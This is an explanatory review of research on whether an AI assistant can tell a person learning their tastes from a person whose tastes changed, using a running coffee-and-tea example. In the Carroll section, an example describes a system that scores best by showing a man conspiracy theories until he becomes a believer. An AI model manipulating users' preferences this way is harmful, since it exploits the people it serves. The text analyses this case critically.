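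Chan and colleagues prove that help can succeed if the person asks for the option with the best average so far more often than for any other. The robot tests every option now and then, on a share of mornings that shrinks towards zero, and otherwise provides what the person has requested most. The occasional cups of tea bring the person's average for tea close to its true value, so their requests change. The guarantee applies to the long run and doesn't limit how many bad cups the person will have to drink first.

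The requests must also tell the robot enough. If there are N options and the robot picks a wrong one with probability f, the person's requests must carry at least

(1 − f) × log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which option is best. With eight options and an error rate of 10%, that is 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7 bits. With two options the formula gives a negative number, so it requires nothing.

### Good learners can be hard to help

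The need for information explains why people who choose better alone do not always do better with help. For example, a person using a strategy called *win-stay-lose-shift* asks for the same drink again after a good cup and for the other drink after a bad one. If 70% of their coffees and 40% of their teas turn out well, then alone they keep switching, drinking coffee two thirds of the time. They have a good cup on 60% of mornings, compared with 70% if they drank only coffee.

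The robot can still infer from their requests how every cup turned out. If it served coffee and the person asks for coffee again, the cup was good. The robot knows as much as if it had tasted the drinks itself, so it can test both and settle on the better one. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot paired with such a person can match the best possible learner when each result is either good or bad.

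A careful person who remembers everything is harder to learn from. If 14 of their 20 coffees and 4 of their 10 teas have been good, coffee keeps the better average whether the next cup is good or bad. They ask for coffee again either way, so the robot learns nothing about that cup. It would have learned 0.88 bits from the person who switches after every bad cup.

Chan and colleagues tested this in simulations with four options and 50 rounds. They trained one robot for each of several ways the simulated person might choose, and another on the assumption that the person already knew their tastes. The table shows how much reward each robot added or lost compared with leaving the simulated person alone.

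| How the simulated person chooses | Robot trained for that strategy | Robot that assumes they know their tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with 10% random picks | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours promising or little-tried options, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Close to the best possible strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

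With the right robot, a person using the win-stay-lose-shift strategy had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy. The loss in the last row comes from imperfect training, since a robot that copied every request would have lost nothing.

When the robot assumed that people already knew their preferences, its help harmed four of the five learners. The assumption also distorted its estimates of their preferences, which after five choices were worse than its initial guess for three of the five strategies. Assuming the wrong kind of learning could also do harm, though a robot trained for the strategy in the first row helped all four of the weaker learners. The people were all simulated using simple rules, and Chan and colleagues leave open how far the results apply to real people.

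The robot's control over what the person tries could also help to detect drift, although the model does not include drift. Suppose a person has had 100 coffees, 70 of them good, and a few teas, half of them good. The robot serves only coffee for 30 mornings. Even if all 30 cups were bad, the person's average for coffee would be 70 out of 130, or 0.54, still above 0.5 for tea. Someone who judges by averages would have no reason to switch, so if they begin to ask for tea most mornings, the cups they were served do not explain the change. Their taste may have drifted, or they may have heard something about tea.

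Two things weaken this test. Many people give recent experience more weight, and ten bad cups in a row could change the mind of someone who judges coffee by the last ten. A month of nothing but coffee may also make the person sick of it, in which case the test has caused the change it was meant to detect.

### Inferring tastes from a learner's progress

An observer can also use a learner's mistakes to infer their preferences. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, give the example of a driver practising on a new circuit. An expert's laps cover only a narrow range of situations, while a beginner gets into trouble and then shows which situations they try to avoid. The method infers the reward function from the direction in which the learner's behaviour improves.

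It assumes that the learner moves a little at each step in whatever direction would raise their expected reward fastest. For the drinks, write p for the probability of choosing tea and d for how much more the person values tea than coffee. The log odds of choosing tea then change at each step by

α × p × (1 − p) × d,

where α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. An observer who knows α and p can work out d from each change. Ramponi and colleagues handle many features at once, with a fixed weight on each, and choose the weights that best fit all the steps together.

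*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) drops the requirement that the reward be a weighted sum of chosen features and estimates it with a neural network. Because behaviour changes from one attempt to the next, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues group neighbouring attempts and treat behaviour within each group as constant. Larger groups reduce noise but mix behaviour from further apart in time. They assume that the observer knows the learning rate and that it is small, so neighbouring attempts are similar.

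Both methods assume that the reward stays fixed while behaviour changes, and their results for the coffee drinker introduced at the start depend on this assumption. The log odds of choosing tea rose from −2 to +2, say by 0.1 a day for 40 days. In story A the person was discovering a fixed taste for tea, and in story B they always knew their taste, but it changed. The log odds rise every day, so the formula gives a positive d on every day, including the first. This is correct for story A. It is wrong for story B, because it implies that the person preferred tea all along, when they at first valued coffee 0.2 more than tea.

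The error may not show up in the fit. When the learning rate is unknown, Ramponi and colleagues estimate a separate rate for each step. With d fixed at 0.2, a rate that starts at about 4.8 on the first day, falls to 2 halfway and rises back to 4.8 reproduces the steady rise exactly. Sivakumar and colleagues assume a known rate, which can't be adjusted to fit each step, so a fixed taste would leave some of the steps in story B unexplained. But that might also happen because the person doesn't learn in the way the formula describes.

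A person can learn gradually *and* have changing tastes. Suppose d has a different value, d_t, at each step. Putting this into the estimate that Ramponi and colleagues derive gives

estimated d = (sum of w_t × d_t) / (sum of w_t), where w_t = (α_t × p_t × (1 − p_t))².

The estimate is a weighted average of the tastes the person held during the observed period. With a constant learning rate, a taste held while the person chose tea about half the time counts nearly six times as much as one held while they chose it 12% of the time. Suppose someone starts out choosing tea and coffee equally often, learns slowly, and values tea 0.2 less than coffee for the first 20 steps and 0.2 more for the next 20. The estimate is then about zero, which would indicate indifference between the drinks even though the person was never indifferent.

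In that case the change is visible in the steps. This person's choices moved towards coffee and then back towards tea, whereas an indifferent person's would not move. An analyst could fit the method to the early and late steps separately and compare the results. Such a clear reversal is hard to explain as learning about a fixed taste, at least if the learner's steps always go in the right direction on average. Real learners also reverse after a run of bad luck, so the analyst would need to know how noisy the steps are.

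### What a change of environment reveals

Even when a person has fixed tastes and knows them, many reward functions can explain their behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review how economists and computer scientists have dealt with this problem. The two fields separately developed nearly the same model, in which a person values an action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what they expect to follow, and chooses more valuable actions more often. An observer therefore can't tell from choices alone how much of an action's value comes from its immediate reward and how much from its expected consequences.

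Suppose a person picks tea over coffee 73% of the time, a log odds of 1.0, and believes that tea gives them 30 more minutes of sleep. In the notation of the information experiments, g + b × 30 = 1.0, where g is the taste for tea apart from sleep and b is the weight on each minute. Infinitely many pairs of g and b satisfy this equation. If the assistant switches the coffee to decaf and tells the person, the difference in sleep disappears and the predicted log odds become g, which differs from pair to pair.

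| What the person cares about | g | b | Tea, ordinary coffee | Tea, decaf coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the taste of the drink | 1.0 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| Only sleep | 0 | 0.033 | 73% | 50% |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.02 | 73% | 60% |

If the person now picks tea 60% of the time, only the last row fits. Behaviour in both environments constrains the reward function much more than behaviour in only one. We can also use the result to predict choices in environments that nobody has tried. If a coffee shortened the person's sleep by only 15 minutes compared with tea, the log odds of picking tea should be 0.4 + 0.02 × 15 = 0.7, or a 67% chance.

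Two environments are just enough to find two unknowns, so some pair of g and b will always fit, even if the person's tastes changed between the two measurements. A third environment can reveal a problem. If the person picks tea 80% of the time with the milder coffee, no fixed g and b of this kind can explain all three results. Repeating the test with ordinary coffee then helps to show why. If they go back to 73%, the model has probably left something out, such as a dislike of the taste of decaf. If they now pick tea 85% of the time, they have changed or learned something.

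Some differences remain hidden in every environment. A person who comes to care twice as much about everything but chooses twice as carelessly makes exactly the same choices as before. When someone's preference for coffee seems to weaken in every situation, they may only be paying less attention.

The method also relies on what the person believes. If nobody tells them that the coffee is decaf, they will go on choosing tea 73% of the time until they notice how they sleep, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that they care only about taste. Economists who use these models try to recover both beliefs and rewards from the same choices, which leaves more unknowns. Rawat and Rust note that when people learn about rewards as they go, the model has to treat their current beliefs, which an observer can't see, as part of their situation.

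Other hidden parts of the situation cause a similar problem. If people respond to something the observer does not record, such as the weather, and it changes steadily through the autumn, their choices will also change steadily, which will look like preference drift.

Large data sets supply many environments without anyone having to create them. Rawat and Rust describe work by Barnes and colleagues (2024), who inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and used them to improve the quality of suggested routes by 16–24%. Each trip offers its own mix of distance, traffic and scenery, so the trade-offs are clear from the data. But the result describes travellers in general, and does not show whether any one driver has started to care more about scenery.

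Economists often use inferred preferences to predict what people would do in an environment that does not exist yet. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Gillingham and colleagues (2022), who estimated what Danish car owners want under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. They calculated that most people would be better off with a lower car tax and a higher petrol tax, assuming that tastes for cars stayed the same. If Denmark cut the tax and people bought very different cars from the ones predicted, either their tastes would have changed in response to the new prices or the original estimate would have been a wrong reward function that happened to fit the data.

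### Actions that change the reward function

An assistant that switches the coffee to learn about a person's tastes assumes that the switch leaves those tastes alone. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption. In an ordinary model of decision-making, an action changes the state of the world. In theirs, it can also change the person's cognitive state, which sets the reward function. The model specifies

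T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to cognitive state θ′, given their current states s and θ and the assistant's action a.

In one example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer, or do nothing, which would let him return to his usual self. The table shows how each version of Bob rates each action.

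| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he usually is | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system's designers add up Bob's ratings as he gives them. Over two rounds, showing conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 = 0 and doing nothing scores 20. Over three rounds, the scores are 100 and 30. A system that plans three or more rounds ahead therefore does best by converting Bob, even though he would have hated the idea at the start.

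Someone who saw only Bob's ratings would see one strong objection followed by lasting approval. A person who expected to hate a new food but loved it would leave the same record. In the assistive bandit, the observer would have to conclude that Bob had likewise misjudged what he would like, because the model allows no other explanation.

Planning less far ahead does not reliably prevent this. A system that considered only two rounds would leave Bob alone, but one that considered only the next click might prefer clickbait, which gets attention now and disappoints people later. Inferring a person's tastes once and serving them forever can also serve the person badly. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that kept serving his original ambition would push him into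 poetry and keep him there.

### Whether separating beliefs from tastes is a value judgment

Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available method would infer from the person in their current cognitive state. If that method confuses beliefs with tastes, a change in belief counts as a change in reward function. They agree that it would be strange to say someone's reward function had changed when only their beliefs had, but they argue that separating the two still requires a normative stance, meaning a view about what *ought* to count. An assistant that tracked Bob's beliefs separately would still need a rule for using them. For example, its designers might have it score every outcome as Bob would if he had accurate beliefs, so that it could not gain by misleading him.

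A second example, with exactly the same numbers as Bob's, supports the wider point. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised, she rates the nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. No rule based only on the numbers can do both, because the numbers are the same.

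The two cases differ in ways that the numbers don't capture, and researchers could check some of those differences. Bob probably approves because he has been misled, so correcting his false beliefs might bring his rating back to −100. Diana may approve because she has learned something true that she forgets when she is tired, such as how much she enjoys a run. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on leaving out such details, but reply that collecting everything relevant from real people would be very hard.

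Their argument is strongest as a claim about what an assistant should do once it knows what happened. A researcher can find out whether Bob's choices moved in line with his beliefs without deciding which Bob to serve. An information intervention on new believers would show how far accurate facts bring their ratings back down. The researcher has to make value judgments when deciding what to do about believers whose ratings don't move, and when applying the definition to borderline cases. For example, someone who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another, and no experiment can decide whether to call that a change of taste or the same taste for food when hungry.

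Carroll and colleagues also outline how an assistant could learn reward functions that change. It would group people who are in the same cognitive state, infer one reward function for each group, and estimate what causes people to move between states from records of those moves. This needs many people and a way to tell which state each is in. The method would probably group a user who has just discovered a long-standing taste for tea with one who has just acquired it. It could then predict what both will order tomorrow, but it could not tell whether the coffees each ordered last month were a mistake.

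### Preferences that change on a fixed schedule

Some recent work lets preferences change but rules out influence on them. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who share a goal over many rounds. Each round, the person knows what they want and takes an action, such as pointing at a menu. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive the same reward. The assistant can see this reward, whereas the robot in the assistive bandit cannot.

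The difficulty is that the person and the assistant have to work out what the person's actions mean without having agreed on a code. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient methods for both that together earn about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the total reward the best fixed code would have earned, apart from a shortfall that becomes negligible per round as the rounds go on. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

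The person's preference may differ in every round, but the whole sequence is fixed before the first round begins. This model can therefore represent a taste that changes with the seasons, but not one that grows because the assistant keeps serving tea. Each model in this section leaves out a different part of the problem.

| Model | Does the person know their tastes? | Can tastes change? | Can the assistant change them? |
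|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | No, they learn from results | No | No |
| Ramponi and colleagues; Sivakumar and colleagues | They are learning to act on them | No | No, the observer only watches |
| Carroll and colleagues | The model does not separate beliefs from tastes | Yes | Yes |
| Ananthakrishnan and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in an order fixed in advance | No |

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that their guarantee depends on fixing the sequence of wishes in advance. Suppose a menu has ten drinks and the person can send only nine different signals. In any fixed sequence, at least one drink comes up no more than a tenth of the time, so a code that ignores it gets at least 90% of the orders right. Now suppose that each morning's wish can depend on how the person and the assistant have behaved so far. Because they choose their codes separately, there is always some drink that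 they have at most an even chance of communicating. If the person always wants such a drink, they get at most half of the orders right. That is below even the lower standard of 57% (63% of 90%), and the shortfall in correct orders grows with every round.

This is a worst case, in which the person's wishes change in whatever way makes them hardest to convey. Real tastes do not change this way, and often move towards what an assistant already provides, which makes them easier to satisfy. So the proof shows that the guarantee no longer holds when an assistant affects what people want, not that the assistant must fail.

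A second difficulty arises even outside the worst case. The comparison is with how well the best code would have done on the preferences that actually occurred. If the assistant affects preferences, a different code would have led to different preferences, so doing well by this measure is little evidence that the person is better off. Bob's system, for example, would score very well on the preferences it gave him.

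Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence can be used to check whether the order really is fixed. They say that a system influences a person if the person's reward function develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. Suppose a company gives 1,000 coffee drinkers an assistant that takes their orders, and the assistant also makes suggestions to a random half of them. Three months later, 30% of the people who got suggestions usually order tea, compared with 18% of the others. The suggestions account for 12 of the 30 percentage points, because 18% would have switched to tea anyway.

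Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing is hard to define. An assistant that makes no suggestions still has to list the drinks in some order. The 12 points also include both people who learned from a suggestion that they like tea and people whose taste the suggestions changed. To tell these groups apart, the company would have to follow up with those who switched, for instance by removing the suggestions for some of them, and choose carefully which question or change to try first.

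## Choosing the question that best separates the explanations

The company whose assistant suggests drinks could follow up with the people who switched to tea by watching their next order, asking whether they are glad they switched, or telling them something new about the coffee. Some of these would be far more informative than others, and each takes up people's time. Bayesian experimental design is a method for choosing between them. The researcher gives each explanation a probability, works out how likely each answer would be if that explanation were true, and asks the question expected to reduce uncertainty the most about which explanation is true.

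### Counting information in bits

Statisticians measure uncertainty about a yes-or-no matter with *entropy*. If the probability of "yes" is p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p).

It is 1 bit when p is 0.5, 0.72 bits when p is 0.8 or 0.2, and 0 when the answer is certain. Suppose that "learned" and "changed" are equally likely, and that a question has two possible answers. The expected information gain is

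gain = H(average probability of "yes") − average of H(probability of "yes" under each explanation).

The first term measures how hard the answer is to predict now. The second measures how hard it would be to predict if we knew which explanation was true. The difference is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the explanation, and only this part of the uncertainty helps to identify the explanation. If one explanation is more likely than the other, the averages give it more weight.

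The tutorial *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* gives the general form. Write m for the explanation, d for the question and y for the answer. The value of the question is

U(d) = E[ log( p(m | y, d) / p(m) ) ],

where p(m) is the probability of the explanation before the answer and p(m | y, d) its probability afterwards. With logarithms to base 2, this equals the difference above.

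*Optimal Bayesian design for model discrimination via classification* (2018) calls this the most popular criterion for telling models apart and traces it to a 1967 paper by Box and Hill. Around 2010, Cavagnaro and other cognitive scientists developed *adaptive design optimisation*, which repeats the calculation after every answer to choose the next question.

### Three questions for a tea drinker

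Suppose the person ordered coffee for years and now orders tea. Under "learned", their tastes stayed the same, but the coffees they drank over the past few months were worse than they expected. Under "changed", they used to prefer coffee and now prefer tea. The assistant then finds out that a fault in the office machine made it brew bad coffee during those months. The table uses invented probabilities for three things the assistant could do.

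| Question | Response | If learned | If changed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer the same choice again | Chooses tea | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 bits |
| Ask whether the change was for the better | Says yes | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.05 bits |
| Explain the fault and say the machine now works | Returns to coffee | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.28 bits |

Both explanations predict the same answer to the first question, so its information gain is zero however often the assistant repeats it. For the news about the machine, the average probability of a return to coffee is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy under either explanation alone is 0.72 bits, so the gain is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. For the request for endorsement, the average probability is 0.8, which has an entropy of 0.72 bits. The entropies under the two explanations are 0.47 and 0.88 bits, so the gain is 0.72 − (0.47 + 0.88)/2 = 0.05 bits. The gain from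 the news is about six times as large.

If the person goes back to coffee, Bayes's rule gives the new probability that they had learned:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80.

Suppose the assistant then finds a second probe of equal strength, and the result again favours learning. The probability rises to

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.94.

If the second result had favoured change, the probability would have fallen back to 0.50. The second probe is also expected to provide less information than the first, 0.18 bits against 0.28, because the assistant already has a good idea of which explanation is right.

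The figure of 0.94 is correct only if the two results are independent given the explanation. A person who went back to coffee to please the assistant might respond to a second probe for the same reason. In the extreme case, the first response fully determines the second, and the probability stays at 0.80. Telling someone twice about the same broken machine therefore counts as only one probe.

The average gain also doesn't show that one answer is more informative than the other. A "yes" to the request for endorsement raises the probability of preference learning only from 0.50 to 0.56, but a "no" lowers it to 0.25. Since the assistant expects a "yes" with 80% probability, asking will usually give it little information.

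The news is a fair probe only if the assistant tells the truth. If the machine worked all along, telling the person it was faulty would give them a false belief, and their next order would reflect that belief.

### Adaptive experiments with people

Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell (2024), in *Knowing what to know*, describe the adaptive procedure as a loop. The experimenter starts with probabilities for each explanation and for its parameters, such as how fast the person learns. A computer finds the question with the highest expected gain, the person answers, and Bayes's rule updates the probabilities for the next round. Researchers have used the procedure to measure individual tastes. *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting* uses it to measure how much people discount delayed rewards.

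Computers seem to be better than people at choosing informative questions. Balietti, Klein and Riedl (2018), in *Fast Model-Selection through Adaptive Design of Experiments Maximizing Information Gain*, collected data from five versions of a simple game in which players have incomplete information. The versions with high expected information gain made it possible to tell models of the players' behaviour apart at lower cost. *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments* reports that Balietti and colleagues also asked experts in economics and behavioural science to set two features of the game. The experts' version cost more and was less informative than the computer's.

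The calculations have to finish while the person waits for the next question. Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026), in *Active Inference with People*, built general software for this and tried it with 200 participants. In an ability test, choosing each item based on earlier answers cut the number of items needed by 30–40%. In a second experiment, the adaptive method identified the best of several treatments up to three times as accurately as a fixed design.

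These experiments measured abilities, treatments and strategies in games. The same software could compare "learned" with "changed" if someone wrote down what each predicts.

### Questions that assume one fixed taste

AI developers use similar methods, called *active preference learning*, to learn what people want. An algorithm chooses which pairs of options to show so that it needs fewer answers than it would with random pairs. In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), a robot looks for questions that are easy to answer and reveal as much as possible about a person's reward function. The formula for the gain is the same as before, but the unknown is now the set of weights in a single reward function, and the method assumes that this function does not change.

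Newer work usually keeps the assumption that preferences don't change. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, assume that one true set of weights produces all of the answers, with some randomness. They argue that an algorithm should concentrate on near-ties. It can stop asking about a pair once it is confident that option A is better than option B, even if it has only a rough idea of how much better. If the likely range of the difference includes zero, it should keep asking, even when that range is narrow. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (2026) lets a system ask users about their priorities. It lists the assumption of unchanging preferences as a limitation and leaves changing ones to future work.

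Such a method could handle the tea drinker badly. If it assumes one fixed taste, then after 40 coffees followed by 40 teas it will estimate that the person likes the two drinks about equally. It will then offer tea against coffee again because the choice is a near-tie, even though the answer gives no information about whether the person learned or changed.

In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated what happens when preferences change partway through elicitation. Their example is deciding which of two patients should get a kidney, given facts such as years on the waiting list and number of dependents. They cite a study by Boerstler and co-authors (2024), who gave real participants 60 kidney comparisons a day for ten days. Many participants weighed the patients' features quite differently from one day to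 the next. On some of the comparisons that appeared every day, 10–18% of a person's answers differed from the answer they gave most often.

The simulated people weighed each patient's features and answered up to 50 questions. After question 10, 20 or 30, their weights changed. Some began using only a single feature, others went from one feature to many, and others switched to entirely new weights. Keswani and colleagues compared two active methods with a method that asked random questions, and measured how well each predicted the person's answers to 1,000 other comparisons.

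Before the change, the active methods were always more accurate than random questions. Afterwards, their accuracy depended on the number of features and how late the change came. With five features, the better active method, which chooses questions by expected information gain, usually regained its lead, within 20 questions on average even after a switch to entirely new weights. With ten features and a change after question 20 or 30, both active methods were often no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, for the rest of the session. They had chosen their questions to suit a preference the person no longer held, and they continued to rely on the old answers.

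The results come from 50 simulated people per setting, whose preferences each changed once and abruptly. Keswani and colleagues say that the active methods would eventually recover with more than 50 questions, but developers use these methods to avoid asking that many.

Two newer simulations suggest that it helps to try some options that don't currently look best. *PEARL* (2026) simulated a recommender in which 75% of users rapidly reversed their preferences over three rounds of training and then settled. Every method did much worse during those rounds. The method under test explored more during them, and by round ten its average reward was 3.6 points higher than that of a greedy method. *PREFER* (2026) simulated a user whose interest shifts from one aspect of product reviews to another. The system's estimates lagged behind the shift. A version that added randomness when choosing what to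 show adapted better than one that did not, apparently because it was less likely to get stuck on its early choices.

Both systems can follow a change without identifying its cause. Both simulations altered the users' preferences directly, so the users never learned anything. A test on simulated learners might have come out differently. *PEARL* also left out preferences that keep drifting at a steady rate, which it describes as unrealistic.

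### Queries that distinguish between types of preference

A few methods allow for more than one reward function. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Dubey, De Peuter and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for designers who may put cost first on some occasions and safety first on others. Each set of priorities is called an archetype. The system can ask two kinds of question, one to identify the archetype behind the person's answers and one to refine the priorities within an archetype. For the first kind, it uses the calculation from the tea example, with archetypes in place of "learned" and "changed", and weights each archetype by how common it is. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the balance between the two kinds of question. The system did better than earlier methods on artificial problems and in a case study of chemical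 process design.

Here each archetype's share of the answers stays constant, so the model can represent someone who moves back and forth between cost and safety but not someone who used to care about cost and no longer does. It also doesn't represent what the person believes about the options, so it can't distinguish a designer who puts safety first after reading an accident report from one who has simply come to care more about safety.

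*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) comes closer, because it models how preferences change. It describes a person as having several moods, each with its own reward function, and rules for how events change the person's mood. An algorithm chooses sequences of questions to learn both the reward functions and the rules. In driving simulations, it efficiently learned how preferences changed in response to events on the road. This would help an assistant predict changes in preferences, but the model represents every change as a change of mood, so a driver who became cautious after learning that the road was icy would appear to have entered a cautious mood.

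None of these systems was designed to separate preference learning from preference change, and no published system seems to choose its questions for that purpose. The main missing part is a pair of models that predict different answers to the same questions, one in which beliefs update while tastes stay fixed and one in which tastes change. The simulated learners that Chan and colleagues paired with a robot could be a starting point for the first model, and the moods could be one for the second.

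Current assistants often do not ask when a user's preferences seem to have changed. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) wrote conversations in which a user's earlier preference was still valid, had become uncertain, or had been replaced. They showed people 500 such conversations, with replies that used different strategies. People chose a reply that simply acted on the earlier preference 90% of the time when it was still valid, but only 6% of the time when the user had revised it. Otherwise, they chose replies that asked a question, checked, kept options open or adjusted.

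Dey and colleagues then tested eight language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. After a revision, the models still mainly acted on the old preference in 52% of their replies. They chose an acceptable reply from a list of four 84% of the time, but only 48% of the replies they wrote themselves used an acceptable strategy. When Dey and colleagues told the models which strategy to use, they followed it 95% of the time, so their difficulty is in deciding to ask. Newer models may do better.

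A model that handled all of these conversations well would still not be separating learning from change. In one example, a woman who prefers savoury food mentions exploring local bakeries and later says that she has come to enjoy something sweet. She may have discovered that she always liked good pastry, or she may have acquired the taste. Dey and colleagues label both as "revised", which is enough for choosing her next snack but does not distinguish the two explanations.

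### When the predictions are wrong

The calculated gain depends on the predicted probabilities. Suppose the assistant expects 80% of learners to return to coffee after hearing about the machine, but only 30% do, because most can't be bothered to switch again. It correctly expects 20% of people whose tastes changed to return. The assistant expects to gain 0.28 bits from the news, but the true gain is about 0.01 bits. It will also draw the wrong conclusion. Each return to coffee multiplies its odds in favour of learning by four, and each refusal divides them by four. Starting from even odds, if a learner returns to coffee after only three of ten such probes, the odds become 256 to 1 that their tastes changed. The assistant might keep choosing these probes throughout because it overestimates their gain.

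Sloman and colleagues found a general version of this problem. In their simulations, when the right model was already known and the aim was to measure something within it, such as how fast a person forgets, adaptive questions did better than a fixed list, even with badly wrong starting assumptions. When researchers want to know *which* model is right, wrong starting assumptions can make the evidence favour the wrong one, and adaptive questions make this worse. Starting assumptions are needed because the predictions of a model such as "learned" depend on how much the person trusts the news and how quickly they revise their estimates, and the researcher has to assume likely values for both.

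Telling learning from change means choosing between models, so it is the more vulnerable case. A researcher could estimate learners' responses from experiments where the tastes are known, such as the one with fictional fruits. It is harder to find people whose tastes are known to have changed without any learning.

*Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* shows how much the choice of questions can affect the conclusion. In the experiment, 326 people chose repeatedly between three options that paid out with different probabilities, and the researchers compared three models of how people choose. Some participants faced payout rates that a computer had selected to separate the models, and the rest faced ordinary ones. The table shows which model best described each person.

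| Model | Computer-selected rates | Ordinary rates |
|---|---|---|
| Tends to repeat a choice that paid | 62 people (37%) | 57 people (36%) |
| Mostly picks the best option so far, and may favour or avoid repeating itself | 75 people (45%) | 22 people (14%) |
| Moves between hidden states | 29 people (18%) | 81 people (51%) |

The computer's version was more informative in the sense that it left less uncertainty about which model fitted each person. But the two versions favour different models, and chance doesn't explain the difference. The computer chose extreme payout rates. In one round, two options always paid and the third never did, so a participant who kept moving between the two winning options revealed a dislike of repeating themselves. People may choose differently in such a predictable setting, and none of the three models allows for a change of strategy. Similarly, a computer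 could find the best question for separating preference learning from preference change, but the question might be so odd that we would learn little about people's ordinary lives from their answers.

Statisticians have proposed ways to guard against wrong models. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) treats design as a game in which nature may depart from the researcher's model by a limited amount and does so in the most damaging way. The researcher chooses the experiment with the best worst case. In the same spirit, suppose the share of learners who return after the news about the machine might be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, which makes the worst-case gain about 0.01 bits. Another probe has predictions of 0.7 and 0.3, each of which might be off by 0.05. Its expected gain is only 0.12 bits, but its worst-case gain is 0.07, so it is the safer choice. *Robust Experimental Design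 via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) changes how the data update the probabilities. This method does about as well as the standard one when the model is right and tends to do better when the model is wrong.

### A third explanation

The calculation only compares the explanations on the list. Suppose the person orders tea mainly because the assistant lists it first, which neither "learned" nor "changed" covers. News about the machine would bring few such people back to coffee, say 20%, the same share as among people whose tastes changed.

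If the person stays with tea after hearing the news, an assistant that considers two explanations assigns a probability of 0.80 to a change in taste. An assistant that considers three explanations, all equally likely at the start, assigns 0.44 to a change in taste, 0.44 to the order of the list, and 0.11 to learning.

The third explanation also changes which question to ask first. The assistant could stop listing tea first and see whether the person goes back to coffee. Suppose 10% of learners and 10% of changed people would go back, compared with 70% of those who had been following the list.

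| Question | Gain with two explanations | Gain with three explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Tell them about the machine | 0.28 bits | 0.25 bits |
| Stop listing tea first | 0 bits | 0.27 bits |

An assistant that considers only learning and change would never reorder the list, because it expects to gain nothing from doing so. It would also have no warning that an explanation was missing, since "changed" accurately predicts that a person will stay with tea. A warning comes only when someone does something unlikely under every explanation considered, such as ordering hot chocolate. It therefore makes sense to include some questions that the calculation would not select, as the simulations did with random questions. The explanations should also include noise, with its rate taken from repeated answers to the same question.

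### Questions that change the person

The calculation so far assumes that the question doesn't affect the person. *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* warns that people may notice that an experiment is adapting to them and behave differently. Some probes could also change the tastes they are meant to measure. Experiments on choice blindness suggest that even asking someone to confirm a preference may strengthen it, and assigning someone a drink for a month could have a much larger effect.

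In *Modeling the Modeler*, Payró and Piermont (2024) set out principles for an analyst who wants to identify a person's utility function from their choices, including that an experiment's value depends only on what it may reveal and that the analyst should always prefer a more informative experiment. They prove that an analyst who follows their principles must rank experiments by the expected value of what they identify, with reduction in entropy as a special case. The principles are convincing when the person's utility function is fixed before the experiment begins, as in their model. If a question can change the person, two equally revealing questions may have very different effects on them, and the analyst can have good reason to choose a less informative question.

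Gautheron and colleagues' method already has room for this, because it adds costs and benefits to the information gain. They use it to phase out test items that take people too long. An assistant could charge for influence in the same way:

score = gain − λ × influence.

Here influence is the probability that the question itself changes the person's taste, and λ is the number of bits the assistant would give up to avoid a change that is sure to happen. The table adds a fourth option, serving properly brewed coffee for two weeks and then letting the person choose. If 90% of learners and 15% of people whose taste has changed would then stay with coffee, this is the most informative probe. However, two weeks of coffee may also revive an old taste.

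| Question | Gain | Influence | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 3 | Score, λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer the same choice again | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Ask whether the change was for the better | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Tell them about the machine | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.28 | **0.22** | −0.12 |
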